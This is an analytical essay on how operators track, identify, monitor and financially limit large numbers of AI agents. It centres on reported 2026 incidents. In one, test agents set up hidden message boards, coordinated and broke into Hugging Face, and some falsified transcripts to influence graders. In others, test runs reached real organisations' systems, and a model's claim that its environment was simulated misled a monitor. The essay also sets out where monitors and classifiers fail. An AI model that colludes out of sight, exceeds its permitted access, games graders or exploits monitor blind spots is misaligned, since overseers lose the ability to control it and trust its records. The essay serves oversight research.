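An operator can send a stop order only to agents it knows about. Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, published in early 2026, found that 21 per cent of organisations had a real-time registry of their agents and 32 per cent relied on records they didn't update in real time, so about half had some kind of list. A further 32 per cent planned to build a registry within a year, 8 per cent had none and 9 per cent were unsure.

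A slightly outdated list may be good enough for assigning owners, but it is much less useful for stopping a tree that can grow to 156 agents within minutes. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of the results, only 28 per cent of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or a system across all their environments. The share that could trace them to a human may be lower, since the figure counts either.

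In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported a third survey, in which 82 per cent of organisations had unknown AI agents in their environments. According to The Paypers, the survey took place online in January and had 418 respondents. An organisation can be sure it had an unknown agent only after finding it, so the figure may partly reflect how hard respondents looked. It also doesn't show how many unknown agents there were or whether they did anything important.

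Companies that sell identity or security products commissioned all three surveys, and they benefit if the problem looks large. The respondents were also professionals who chose to answer, which makes the exact percentages doubtful. Still, all three surveys found that many organisations lack basic records of their agents. They may understate how many agents go unrecorded in delegation trees, because a company could list "purchasing assistant" in its registry and consider the registry complete, although the assistant starts dozens of sub-agents a day.

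### Borrowed identities and nominal owners

An identifier leads to the right person only if other agents can't use it. In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues describe how an attacker can alter a genuine ID in transit, forge a new one, or present a genuine ID that belongs to another instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against alteration and forgery, but they don't stop an attacker from using another instance's ID, because its signature is valid.

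Many access tokens work for whoever holds them. A stricter design ties the token to a secret key and requires the caller to prove it has the key. South notes that the OpenID Foundation's security rules for bank transfers and similar transactions already require tokens of this kind. South also describes SPIRE, software that automatically gives each program a short-lived identity, so that operators don't need to leave permanent keys in files. SPIRE works well within one company, which controls the machines and can check which program is requesting an identity. Another company can't check this and would have to trust the first. How organisations should check one another's agents, and how this would affect privacy, is a separate problem.

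Even a key that nobody can copy doesn't identify every agent behind a request. If agent B persuades agent A, which holds the key, to send a request, the log correctly shows that A sent it. B's part appears only if A or the harness also recorded B's message. Agents that operate a web browser while logged in as an employee are harder still to identify. South writes that it is nearly impossible to distinguish their actions from the user's.

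An agent can also have an identifier but no traceable owner. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has relied on registration that lets any program obtain an identifier from a server. South criticises this because it creates large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or organisation. A service could tell such agents apart and block one that misbehaved, but it couldn't find out whom to hold responsible, and the blocked agent's operator could register again.

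Recording an agent's owner isn't enough when several people share the agent. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a team chat. The agent has the officer's access to salary data, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. The officer is the recorded owner, but a colleague asked the question, so a useful log would have to record who asked each time. South finds that no popular protocol supports agents that serve several people with different permissions.

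An owner also needs some real control. A manager who nominally owns 156 agents can't read everything they do, so holding the manager responsible for every decision would mostly provide someone to blame. It is more reasonable to hold the manager responsible for setting permissions and budgets and for responding promptly when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching responsibility to roles that the organisation assigns in advance, which also helps when an owner changes jobs.

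### Harm without a decisive agent

Some harms have no single culprit even when every identifier is genuine. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm. If 30 agents each send 40 requests a minute to a stock database that can handle 1,000, the database receives 1,200 and fails, even though every agent may have stayed within its own limit. Removing any four agents would still leave 1,040 requests, so an investigator would have no basis for blaming one agent more than another.

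Identifiers still help in this case, because the investigator can see which agents took part and contact all their owners. With one shared account, the investigator might not even learn that there were 30 agents. But none of the owners did anything wrong. The operator could have prevented the failure by limiting the agents' combined traffic, so the most useful person to name in advance is whoever is responsible for the database and can set that limit.

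## The case for watching what agents do

Suppose a research agent in the purchasing example copies an attacker's bank details from the supplier's website into a shared file, and the payment agent uses them to send the $720. The money would go to the attacker, even though the payment service could verify every signature behind the payment and nothing in the ledger or credentials would look suspicious.

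Supporters of behavioural monitoring argue that overseers therefore have to examine agents' actions and messages as well as their budgets and identities. The main difficulty is the volume of actions and messages to examine. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems days or months earlier, although much of the evidence was already in the companies' records.

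### Joining records into a trace

An activity log normally records the time of each action, the agent's identifier, the tool it used and the result. A harness can also record handoffs (the instructions a parent gives a sub-agent and the answer the sub-agent returns), the files agents read and write, and the messages they exchange. Many operators also keep the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. An agent's transcript is the full record of its run.

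The misdirected payment would leave entries like these:

| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10.02 | Research agent, buy-7/1 | Reads the supplier's website |
| 10.03 | Research agent, buy-7/1 | Saves new bank details to the shared file |
| 10.09 | Payment agent, buy-7/2/1 | Reads the shared file |
| 10.15 | Payment agent, buy-7/2/1 | Pays $720 into the new account |

Each entry looks harmless by itself. To trace the whole job, an investigator can collect every entry whose identifier begins with "buy-7" from the harness, the file store and the payment service, and sort them by time. The shared file connects the two agents. A fingerprint of its contents, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, confirms that the payment agent read the version the research agent had saved. The three systems' clocks also have to agree, because a ten-minute error could make it look as if the payment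 agent read the file before the details changed.

The same records can form an interaction graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow wherever one passes another an instruction, a message or a file. The research and payment agents have different parents, so the delegation tree doesn't link them directly, but the interaction graph does because a file passed between them. An overseer can learn from the arrows without reading any messages. For example, if 200 agents should be working in isolation, even one arrow is worth investigating.

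### How much people can review

Suppose those 200 agents each take 60 actions an hour, or 12,000 in total. If a person needs a minute to judge an action, reviewing everything would take 200 people, one for each agent. The operator might instead review a random 1 per cent, which is 120 actions an hour and needs two people. If reviewers examine a fraction *f* of the actions and *m* of all the actions are harmful, the chance of examining at least one harmful action is about

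1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

If the operator reviews a random 1 per cent of actions, the chance of seeing at least one harmful action is about 10 per cent if there are ten and about 50 per cent if there are seventy. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of ten, the operator would have to review about 26 per cent of all actions, which would take 52 people. Random sampling can therefore reveal behaviour that many agents share, but it is a poor way to find rare events.

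Reviewers who see isolated actions would also miss the misdirected payment, which looks wrong only in context. For the same amount of work, they could read everything that two of the 200 agents did in an hour. But if one agent took all ten harmful actions, they would have only a 1 per cent chance of choosing that agent.

An automated reviewer, usually another language model, can read everything and pass suspicious cases to people. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If ten of 12,000 actions were harmful, it would flag nine of them and about 120 harmless ones. Two people could nearly keep up with those 129 flags, though 93 per cent would be false alarms. They would do about as much work as with the random sample, but would see nine harmful actions instead of probably none.

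### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, running without the safeguards in its commercial products, could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI says agents should stay isolated from one another in most of its training and tests. But these agents could all reach an internal service for installing software, and they used it as a message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with help from a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and gained access to parts of its production systems.

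Reading all the messages at ten seconds each would have taken a person about 194 hours. But nobody had to read them to see that something was wrong, because the agents should have been isolated and unable to exchange any messages.

METR combined the messages with about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct who had assigned work to whom. One agent had become a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 runs chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this agent, often through other agents. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 17 to 48 per cent.

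OpenAI's test had launched these agents separately rather than through the coordinator, so a delegation tree would have shown no connection between them. A stop order sent down from the coordinator would have reached none of the agents it was directing. Investigators needed the interaction graph to see which agents were working together.

In its technical report, OpenAI lists several earlier signals.

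| Date in 2026 | What people or software noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the service |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced this to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | Staff rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
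| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | The security tool detected unusual requests linked to the service | Staff began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The attribution on 20 July came from a form of reconciliation. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service.

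### Why the signals did not stop the runs

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company "missed and failed to act on" the warnings. The timeline supports "failed to act" better than "missed", because people noticed the agents' behaviour in May, June and early July.

OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, but the nature of the test probably played a part. Agents in a hacking test are expected to look like hackers, so someone who traced the alert to the test could easily have thought the test explained it. To see the problem, they needed to know which systems the agents were allowed to attack, and that the agents should not have been communicating.

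The information also stayed with the people who first saw it. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff therefore treated the episode mainly as a break-in to one service. They repaired the service and removed the credential that many agents had shared, but agents had another board running within about a day of the tests resuming. A trace that connected the May observation with the June and July alerts might have shown leaders that agents were repeatedly finding ways to communicate.

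OpenAI had monitored chains of thought before, but mostly for agents doing internal coding work, not for research tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible but generous, since OpenAI already knew what had happened when it assessed the monitor. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. An earlier alert alone would not have been enough, because staff already had one two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

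Even on 19 July, staff began stopping the runs at 17.37, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12.03. During that time, at 14.43, agents obtained credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert.

### What Anthropic's scan missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The tests should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the incidents.

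Six runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, using automated tools.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its first review had relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts. The search missed a whole set from runs that also had internet access, so the reviewer never received those transcripts and couldn't flag them. Staff found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

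A simpler alert, triggered whenever an agent asks to stop but keeps running, might have caught the January incident without any judgement about the agent's motives. The test's target had become unreachable, and the agent tried to abandon the task eight times. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a fault in the harness prevented it from stopping. Monitoring failed to end the run, which stopped only when its token budget ran out. By then the agent had already entered another organisation's systems.

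Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software first selected the 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed roughly 77 working years, so automated review was the only realistic option.

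Delay in detection remains a serious weakness. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The office also doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case took about seven months to find. Records this old can still show victims that they need to change their passwords, but they come too late to prevent the harm.

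### What the two companies changed

Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious, to detect attempts to escape a test or use the internet unexpectedly. The classifier blocks suspicious actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal agents. It asked outside testers to monitor agents continuously, tell the monitor what each test permits, and check beforehand that the test can be solved.

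OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to research tests and aims to cover every model that has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building tools that would stop all runs of a given type at once, and a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page.

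The new default addresses the decision of 27 June. An on-call employee would treat doubt as a reason to pause the test and would need positive evidence to let it continue. Still, the two half-hours together allow up to an hour of activity, enough for the 200 agents in the earlier example to take 12,000 actions. Operators therefore need to block dangerous or irreversible actions in advance, as Anthropic's classifier is meant to do.

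Operators can also make better choices about which runs to watch. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. An operator with a few reviewers would have done much better to assign them to long, stuck runs than to a random sample.

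### Tired reviewers and unreliable monitors

In the earlier example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 93 per cent of the time. This makes careless reviewing hard to notice, and tempting for anyone with a long queue. Anthropic reports a similar problem in its checks on training exercises. By spring 2026, automated monitors were flagging faulty exercises faster than people could handle them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

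Automated reviewers have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested the classifier that checks actions in its coding product on transcripts of the first three incidents it found. The classifier would have blocked 66 per cent of actions in the Claude Mythos 5 incident, 55 per cent in the Opus 4.7 incident, and 7 per cent in the incident involving an unreleased research model. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the run looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise. If so, the classifier failed for a reason similar to the one that may have misled OpenAI's on-call staff. Stricter classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they flag so much legitimate work.

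Investigators face the same limits afterwards. METR had to leave much of its analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents", and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although the total also covered experiments. At that rate, studying all 141,006 of Anthropic's runs as closely would have cost about $43 million, so investigations like METR's are practical only after a cheaper monitor has found a serious case.

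The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated because they expected the test's scoring software to read them. The changes were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different copies of the records, but neither fully resolves the discrepancy. Either way, operators should store logs where agents can't alter them and compare them with records from the network or other services.

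### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. OpenAI found that its models wrote openly about trying to deceive the test's graders. But the chain of thought may omit or misstate what drives the model's behaviour, so a monitor that relies on it can draw the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic ran another monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, in which the model had repeatedly written that the internet it was using was simulated. The monitor accepted this and flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers showed it only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50 per cent.

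In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour, largely because Claude had said it believed the systems were simulated. In September, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's account. Researchers had restarted the run from various points with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

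Hiding the reasoning from monitors would also be unsafe. In the research model's incident, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. An operator could run two monitors, one that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and investigate if either raised a flag. On Anthropic's figures, the pair would have caught all three incidents. But if each monitor flagged a different 1 per cent of harmless actions, the operator in the earlier example would get about 240 false alarms an hour instead of 120.

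These records could also become less useful. Anthropic found that it had accidentally included chains of thought in what it rewarded during a fraction of its training runs, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI has published tests for tracking whether chain-of-thought monitoring remains reliable.

### Privacy and gaps in the record

Complete logs can record private information as well as agents' mistakes. An agent that sorts a manager's email may copy an employee's medical leave or a customer's bank details into its transcript. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads entire conversations, including employees' messages, but sends only the problematic-looking ones to human reviewers. That limits how many colleagues see private material, though the system still processes all of it. Operators can also reduce the risk by removing passwords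 and personal details before storage and deleting routine logs after a fixed period. But if Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would not have found the January incident in August.

Privacy also conflicts with outside scrutiny. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive wants a law requiring companies to publish both what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompt, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far the agents exceeded their instructions. But publishing everything could expose victims, which is why Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts. Giving independent investigators confidential access, as OpenAI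 did with METR, seems a reasonable compromise for serious cases.

Monitoring can also miss whole groups of agents. IT Brief Australia reports that less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic falls outside the company's monitor, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Those set-ups are also where a budget ledger or agent registry is most likely to have a gap.

Even agents that an operator monitors can communicate in places it doesn't think to check. After OpenAI published its report, six independent investigators found that its agents had also left messages for one another on ten outside websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, according to ITPro, citing Reuters. OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing its agents' activity and prioritizing the most serious cases. The websites' pages contained evidence of these exchanges, which people outside the company made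 public before OpenAI did.

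## The case for checks by cloud providers, payment services and governments

An operator's budgets, identifiers and monitors cover only what passes through its own systems. If an agent uses the operator's mailbox to sign up for a free server trial, for example, the hosting firm knows about the account before the operator does. Supporters of outside checks therefore want cloud providers and payment services to identify their customers, keep records that agents can't alter, and cut off accounts that cause harm. They also want governments to require these measures, because a provider that checks its customers may lose some to one that doesn't.

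Some evidence suggests that such checks hinder agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models could start servers at cloud providers but fell short of full replication, largely because they struggled with identity verification. This finding applies only to agents that have to rent servers, because an agent that breaks into a server doesn't face that check.

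### Three settings and the controls lost in each

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as when an insurer processes claims with its own software. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties on the public internet, and nobody sets rules for all of them.

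| What an overseer wants to do | One organisation governs | Several share rules | No one governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an agent | Check its own registry and logs | Use a shared identity system, if the members have built one | Rely on operators who volunteer the information |
| Stop an agent | Stop any of them | Stop its own and ask the platform to suspend others | Stop only its own |
| Undo a mistaken deal | Roll it back internally | Use a cooling-off period or dispute process | Hope that the other side agrees |
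| Notice a pattern across many agents | Search its own records | Rely on the platform to combine members' data | Piece together whatever others share |

A company that joins a marketplace can no longer act alone. If its agent orders the wrong goods, the seller may ship them before anyone notices. The company's logs also don't cover what happens on the seller's side. Reid and colleagues suggest that each member sign the record of what its own agents did. Signing commits the member to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

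On the open internet, the company also has no platform to appeal to. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but nobody does this for agents that people host themselves. Websites had a similar problem with the certificates they need for encrypted connections, until a free service called Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no organisation with both the standing and the money to build one.

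Without such an issuer, the number of identities can be a poor guide to the number of people. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents. One person with 88 identities can use them to make a dishonest seller look popular, in what is known as a Sybil attack.

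An operator can also enter the open setting by accident, for example if a stranger persuades its customer-service agent to continue a conversation on an outside channel. OpenAI's July tests were also supposed to stay within one organisation, but the agents ended up in Hugging Face's systems.

### How an agent holds and spends money

A delegated card lets a cardholder authorise an agent to make purchases. Mastercard launched such a service, Agent Pay, in Australia in January 2026, and Visa and Stripe introduced similar ones around the same time. Reid and colleagues say that the merchant, its bank and the bank that issued the card can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. A cardholder with many sub-agents may still need their own records to tell which one made it.

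An operator can put a fixed sum into a prepaid account and give the agent access to that account alone. The agent can't lose more than the balance unless somebody tops it up. Brokerage accounts for agents keep funds separate in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites a July 2026 filing in which the brokerage Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 such accounts holding more than $100 million, or about $1,000 each. Robinhood counted accounts opened, whether or not they were in use.

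Payment protocols let agents pay for single web requests. The web's early designers reserved error code 402 for "Payment Required", but the idea never caught on. Allen and colleagues explain that people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Agents can decide much faster, within a policy the user sets once. Under the x402 protocol, a website answers a request with code 402 and a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Most of these payments use stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue the main stablecoins, can freeze them and do so in response to sanctions requests.

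A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a secret key that authorises transfers, and an agent can create one without registering anywhere. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) compares ways to hold the key and rates a plain key held by the user as the least suitable option for agents, because there is usually no limit on what a thief could take. Alternatively, a custody company can keep the key and check each transfer against a policy before signing. A smart account can give the agent a temporary key with limited powers, and a program on the blockchain (a transaction record shared by many computers) enforces the account's rules.

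| Way of paying | Who can see the payment | Who can block it | What links it to a principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated card | The merchant and both banks | The issuing bank or the cardholder | The cardholder's bank records |
| Prepaid account | The account provider and the recipient | The account provider | The records of whoever opened and funded it |
| x402 with stablecoins | The seller and anyone who reads the blockchain | The token's issuer, or a custody company if there is one | Records held by the custody company or the exchange that sold the tokens |
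| Wallet with a self-held key | Usually anyone who reads the blockchain, but without a name | Usually nobody, apart from limits set in advance | Nothing, unless the money passes through a business that checks identity |

The differences matter most after a mistake. If the payment agent in the earlier example had sent the attacker $720 by card, the company could have disputed the charge with its bank, but a transfer on a blockchain is final. A stablecoin issuer could in principle freeze the money before the attacker moved it on, but it may take a small company's complaint less seriously than a sanctions request.

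Allen and colleagues recommend limits that take effect before any harm, such as caps on spending and on the rate of transactions. They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent after its spending suddenly speeds up. With a cap of $100 a day, an agent with $5,000 could move at most $3,000 in 30 days. But no cap would cover money that the agent earned through a second wallet.

Investigators can often follow money from wallet to wallet on a public blockchain, though privacy coins such as Zcash can hide the amounts and the parties. They are most likely to learn a name when someone exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In the US, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, reinforces this by classifying exchanges as regulated money transmitters, but not people who merely use virtual currency. An agent that holds its own keys and trades directly with other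 agents can therefore avoid the businesses that check identity, unless it needs to convert cryptocurrency to dollars to pay rent.

FinCEN extended the category in 2019 to mixers, services that pool transfers to hide where the money came from. Allen and colleagues describe this as the legal basis for the US prosecution of Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash. The argument in that case was more about whether maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business than about who first wrote the code. Courts might face the same question about a person whose agent sets up and runs a payment service for them.

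*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that financial firms adopt "Know Your Agent" checks. A firm would establish which legal person is behind an agent, which model and tools the agent uses, what it may spend, and what evidence connects its actions to an instruction. The firm would have to keep checking, since an operator can change an agent's model or tools after the account opens. If an agent uses a wallet with a self-held key, there is no firm to run these checks.

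### Customer checks for computing power

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed similar rules for providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networking). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the proposal to two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, called for providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. An order from October 2023 extended this to foreign companies that resell US services, and also called for reports on the training of large AI models.

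The National Law Review summarises the proposal's three main parts. Providers would need a written programme for identifying customers, much like a bank's. The department could restrict access for certain foreign customers or customers in certain countries. Providers and their foreign resellers would also have to report when they knew a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Mondaq, they would have a year after the final rule to set up their identification programmes.

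Customer records would be much more useful than reports on model training for finding unrecorded agents, because an agent only needs to run a model, and a single rented processor can be enough for that. Executive Order 13984 lists the records that providers should keep on foreign customers, including their name and address, how they pay, and the IP addresses they connect from. If one card or wallet paid for forty accounts under forty names, the payment records would connect them.

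However, verifying the account holder doesn't show who is using the account. In the three-person agency's case, the attackers used a genuine customer's keys, so even a perfect identity check would have led investigators to the victim. The provider would also have had to notice that the use was unusual.

The proposal does not seem to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy, lists it as not yet enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, though he had issued the 2021 order himself in his first term. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by the identity-verification company VOVE ID, also treats the final rule as still to come. It adds that by January 2026 the department had made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips. If so, the US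 checks some foreign buyers of chips more strictly than people who rent the same chips by the hour. VOVE ID has a commercial interest in such rules, so its account should be read with some caution.

Outside checks also depend on someone reporting what they find. Bengio and colleagues report that most AI risk management is voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are making some practices legal requirements. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Both laws place these duties on model developers, so neither requires a hosting firm to report suspicious accounts it finds.

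### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest drawing a boundary around markets in which agents trade with one another and controlling what crosses it. They call such markets a sandbox economy, and call it permeable if events inside can easily affect the human economy, or the reverse. They expect that, without deliberate planning, a large and permeable agent economy will emerge. They worry that the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, could be repeated across many more markets.

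Giving agents their own currency and regulating its exchange for ordinary money is one way to make the boundary less permeable. Suppose a company buys 1,000 agent credits for $1,000, and a fraudulent agent tricks the company's agents out of 800 of them within a minute. If each account can exchange only 100 credits a day, the fraudster can take out at most $100 before a person reviews the case the next morning. An administrator could then freeze the other 700 credits and return them.

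Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated monitors flag suspicious activity, a second automated layer place temporary holds and gather evidence, and human experts handle only the hardest cases. Agents could carry signed credentials, such as a marketplace's statement that a seller has completed its past deals. Lawmakers could go further and ban transactions with unregistered agents.

None of this has been tried at scale, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small supervised trials, for example on a university campus's energy grid. They accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, because agents have to buy things that people want. No single organisation can decide how open the economy is, so governments and companies would have to coordinate.

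How well unaccounted use can be tracked depends largely on what the currency can buy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some agent currencies could be tied to shared computing power. An agent needs computing power to start more agents, so it could use such a currency to do harm without exchanging any credits for dollars. A limit at the currency exchange would therefore not be enough, and sellers of computing power inside the boundary would also need to check their customers.

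### Objections and replies

One objection is that these records would expose innocent people. A list of everyone who rents a server could help a government find the owner of a critical website, and an agent's payments could reveal which clinic its user visits. Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs in response, which are cryptographic methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, or that it belongs to a registered group without disclosing its identity.

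These proofs can protect a buyer from a seller, but they can also make oversight harder. Tomašev and colleagues want proofs that observers can't link over time, which would also stop an overseer from noticing that forty payments came from one delegation tree. Yet they also want a tamper-proof record of every agent's actions. A possible compromise is for an independent body to hold the link between a proof and a person and release it only under a court order. Users would have to trust that body to resist both hackers and governments.

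A related proposal, proof of personhood, would give each person a single credential, so that nobody could pose as more than one person. In some versions, people who are already verified confirm new users. Worldcoin scans the user's iris, and Tomašev and colleagues say that it creates a unique code without storing the scan. Many people might still refuse an eye scan if it were required for tasks such as having an agent book a hotel.

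Identity checks also cost small customers more relative to their spending. Slack, Duffy and colleagues call the US proposal potentially burdensome in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, and note that its definition extends to services such as domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. If a check cost $5, it would double the first month's bill for a hobbyist with a $5 server, while a company spending $10,000 would hardly notice.

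An exemption for small accounts would help hobbyists, but it could also help a replicating agent. At the earlier running cost of $24 a day, one copy costs $720 a month, so if accounts below $1,000 a month were exempt, each copy could rent its own server without a check. It would be better to base the exemption on hardware. Providers could exempt a $5 server, which is too weak to run a capable model, and check customers who rent powerful processors. An agent on the cheap server would have to call a model elsewhere, and the company selling access to that model would have a record of the calls.

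People who want to avoid checks could move to lax providers. The US proposal would cover foreign resellers of American services but not foreign companies that run their own data centres, although export conditions on chips might reach some of them. Even an incomplete system could still raise costs. In the growth example, the copies would stop multiplying if the remaining unchecked providers charged $30 a day instead of $24, but fraud that earned $100 a day would still be profitable.

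Computers that people own outright are the hardest case, because their owners don't need a cloud provider and a check at the point of sale doesn't cover chips already sold. But a fleet of agents can't outgrow its owner's machines unless the owner buys or rents more, or the agents break into someone else's. If they break in, the victim's provider may be the only business able to notice, and in the agency's case AWS was slow to do so.

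## Whether spending records reveal harmful activity

People who favour budgets expect most misuse to show up in spending records eventually, because agents can hardly run without using metered resources. People who favour monitoring expect misuse to cost too little to notice, or to be hidden by normal variation in legitimate spending. This is their biggest disagreement, and each side can cite a case from 2026.

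### What reconciliation measures

If *P* is the total that a provider meters over some period, and *A* is the part that the operator's ledger assigns to known agents, the unaccounted use is

*U* = *P* − *A*

If the provider reports 1,000,000 tokens and the ledger assigns 930,000, then 70,000 tokens, or 7 per cent, are unaccounted for.

Some of that gap may have a harmless cause, such as a call just before midnight, which can fall on different days in the two records. tianpan.co's *Token Accounting Drift* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, recommends a daily job that matches the provider's records to the operator's by request ID and alerts someone if the totals differ by more than perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The troubleshooting guide for LiteLLM, a gateway between programs and model providers, treats counts within about 10 per cent of each other as agreeing. A gap of 7 per cent would therefore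 trigger an alert set at 5 per cent but fall within the other limits.

The formula also misses several kinds of misuse. If a known agent does unauthorised work under its own identifier, the ledger includes that work in *A*, so *U* doesn't change. *P* doesn't include use of an unmetered workstation or of a provider the operator doesn't know about. Errors can also cancel out. If the ledger counts 50,000 tokens twice for one agent and misses 50,000 that another agent used, *U* is zero. Matching individual requests would expose both errors.

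Providers' records are often too coarse to identify an agent. According to OpenAI's *Usage* reference, customers can group their figures for generated speech by project, user, access key or model, but not by agent, so the figures don't show which agent used a shared key. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that a small rise in combined spending, from $22,000 to $22,500 a month, can hide a few unusually expensive requests.

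Token use can also be checked more quickly than spending. OpenAI provides usage figures by the minute but only daily totals for costs, according to its *Costs* reference page.

### When the accounts exposed something

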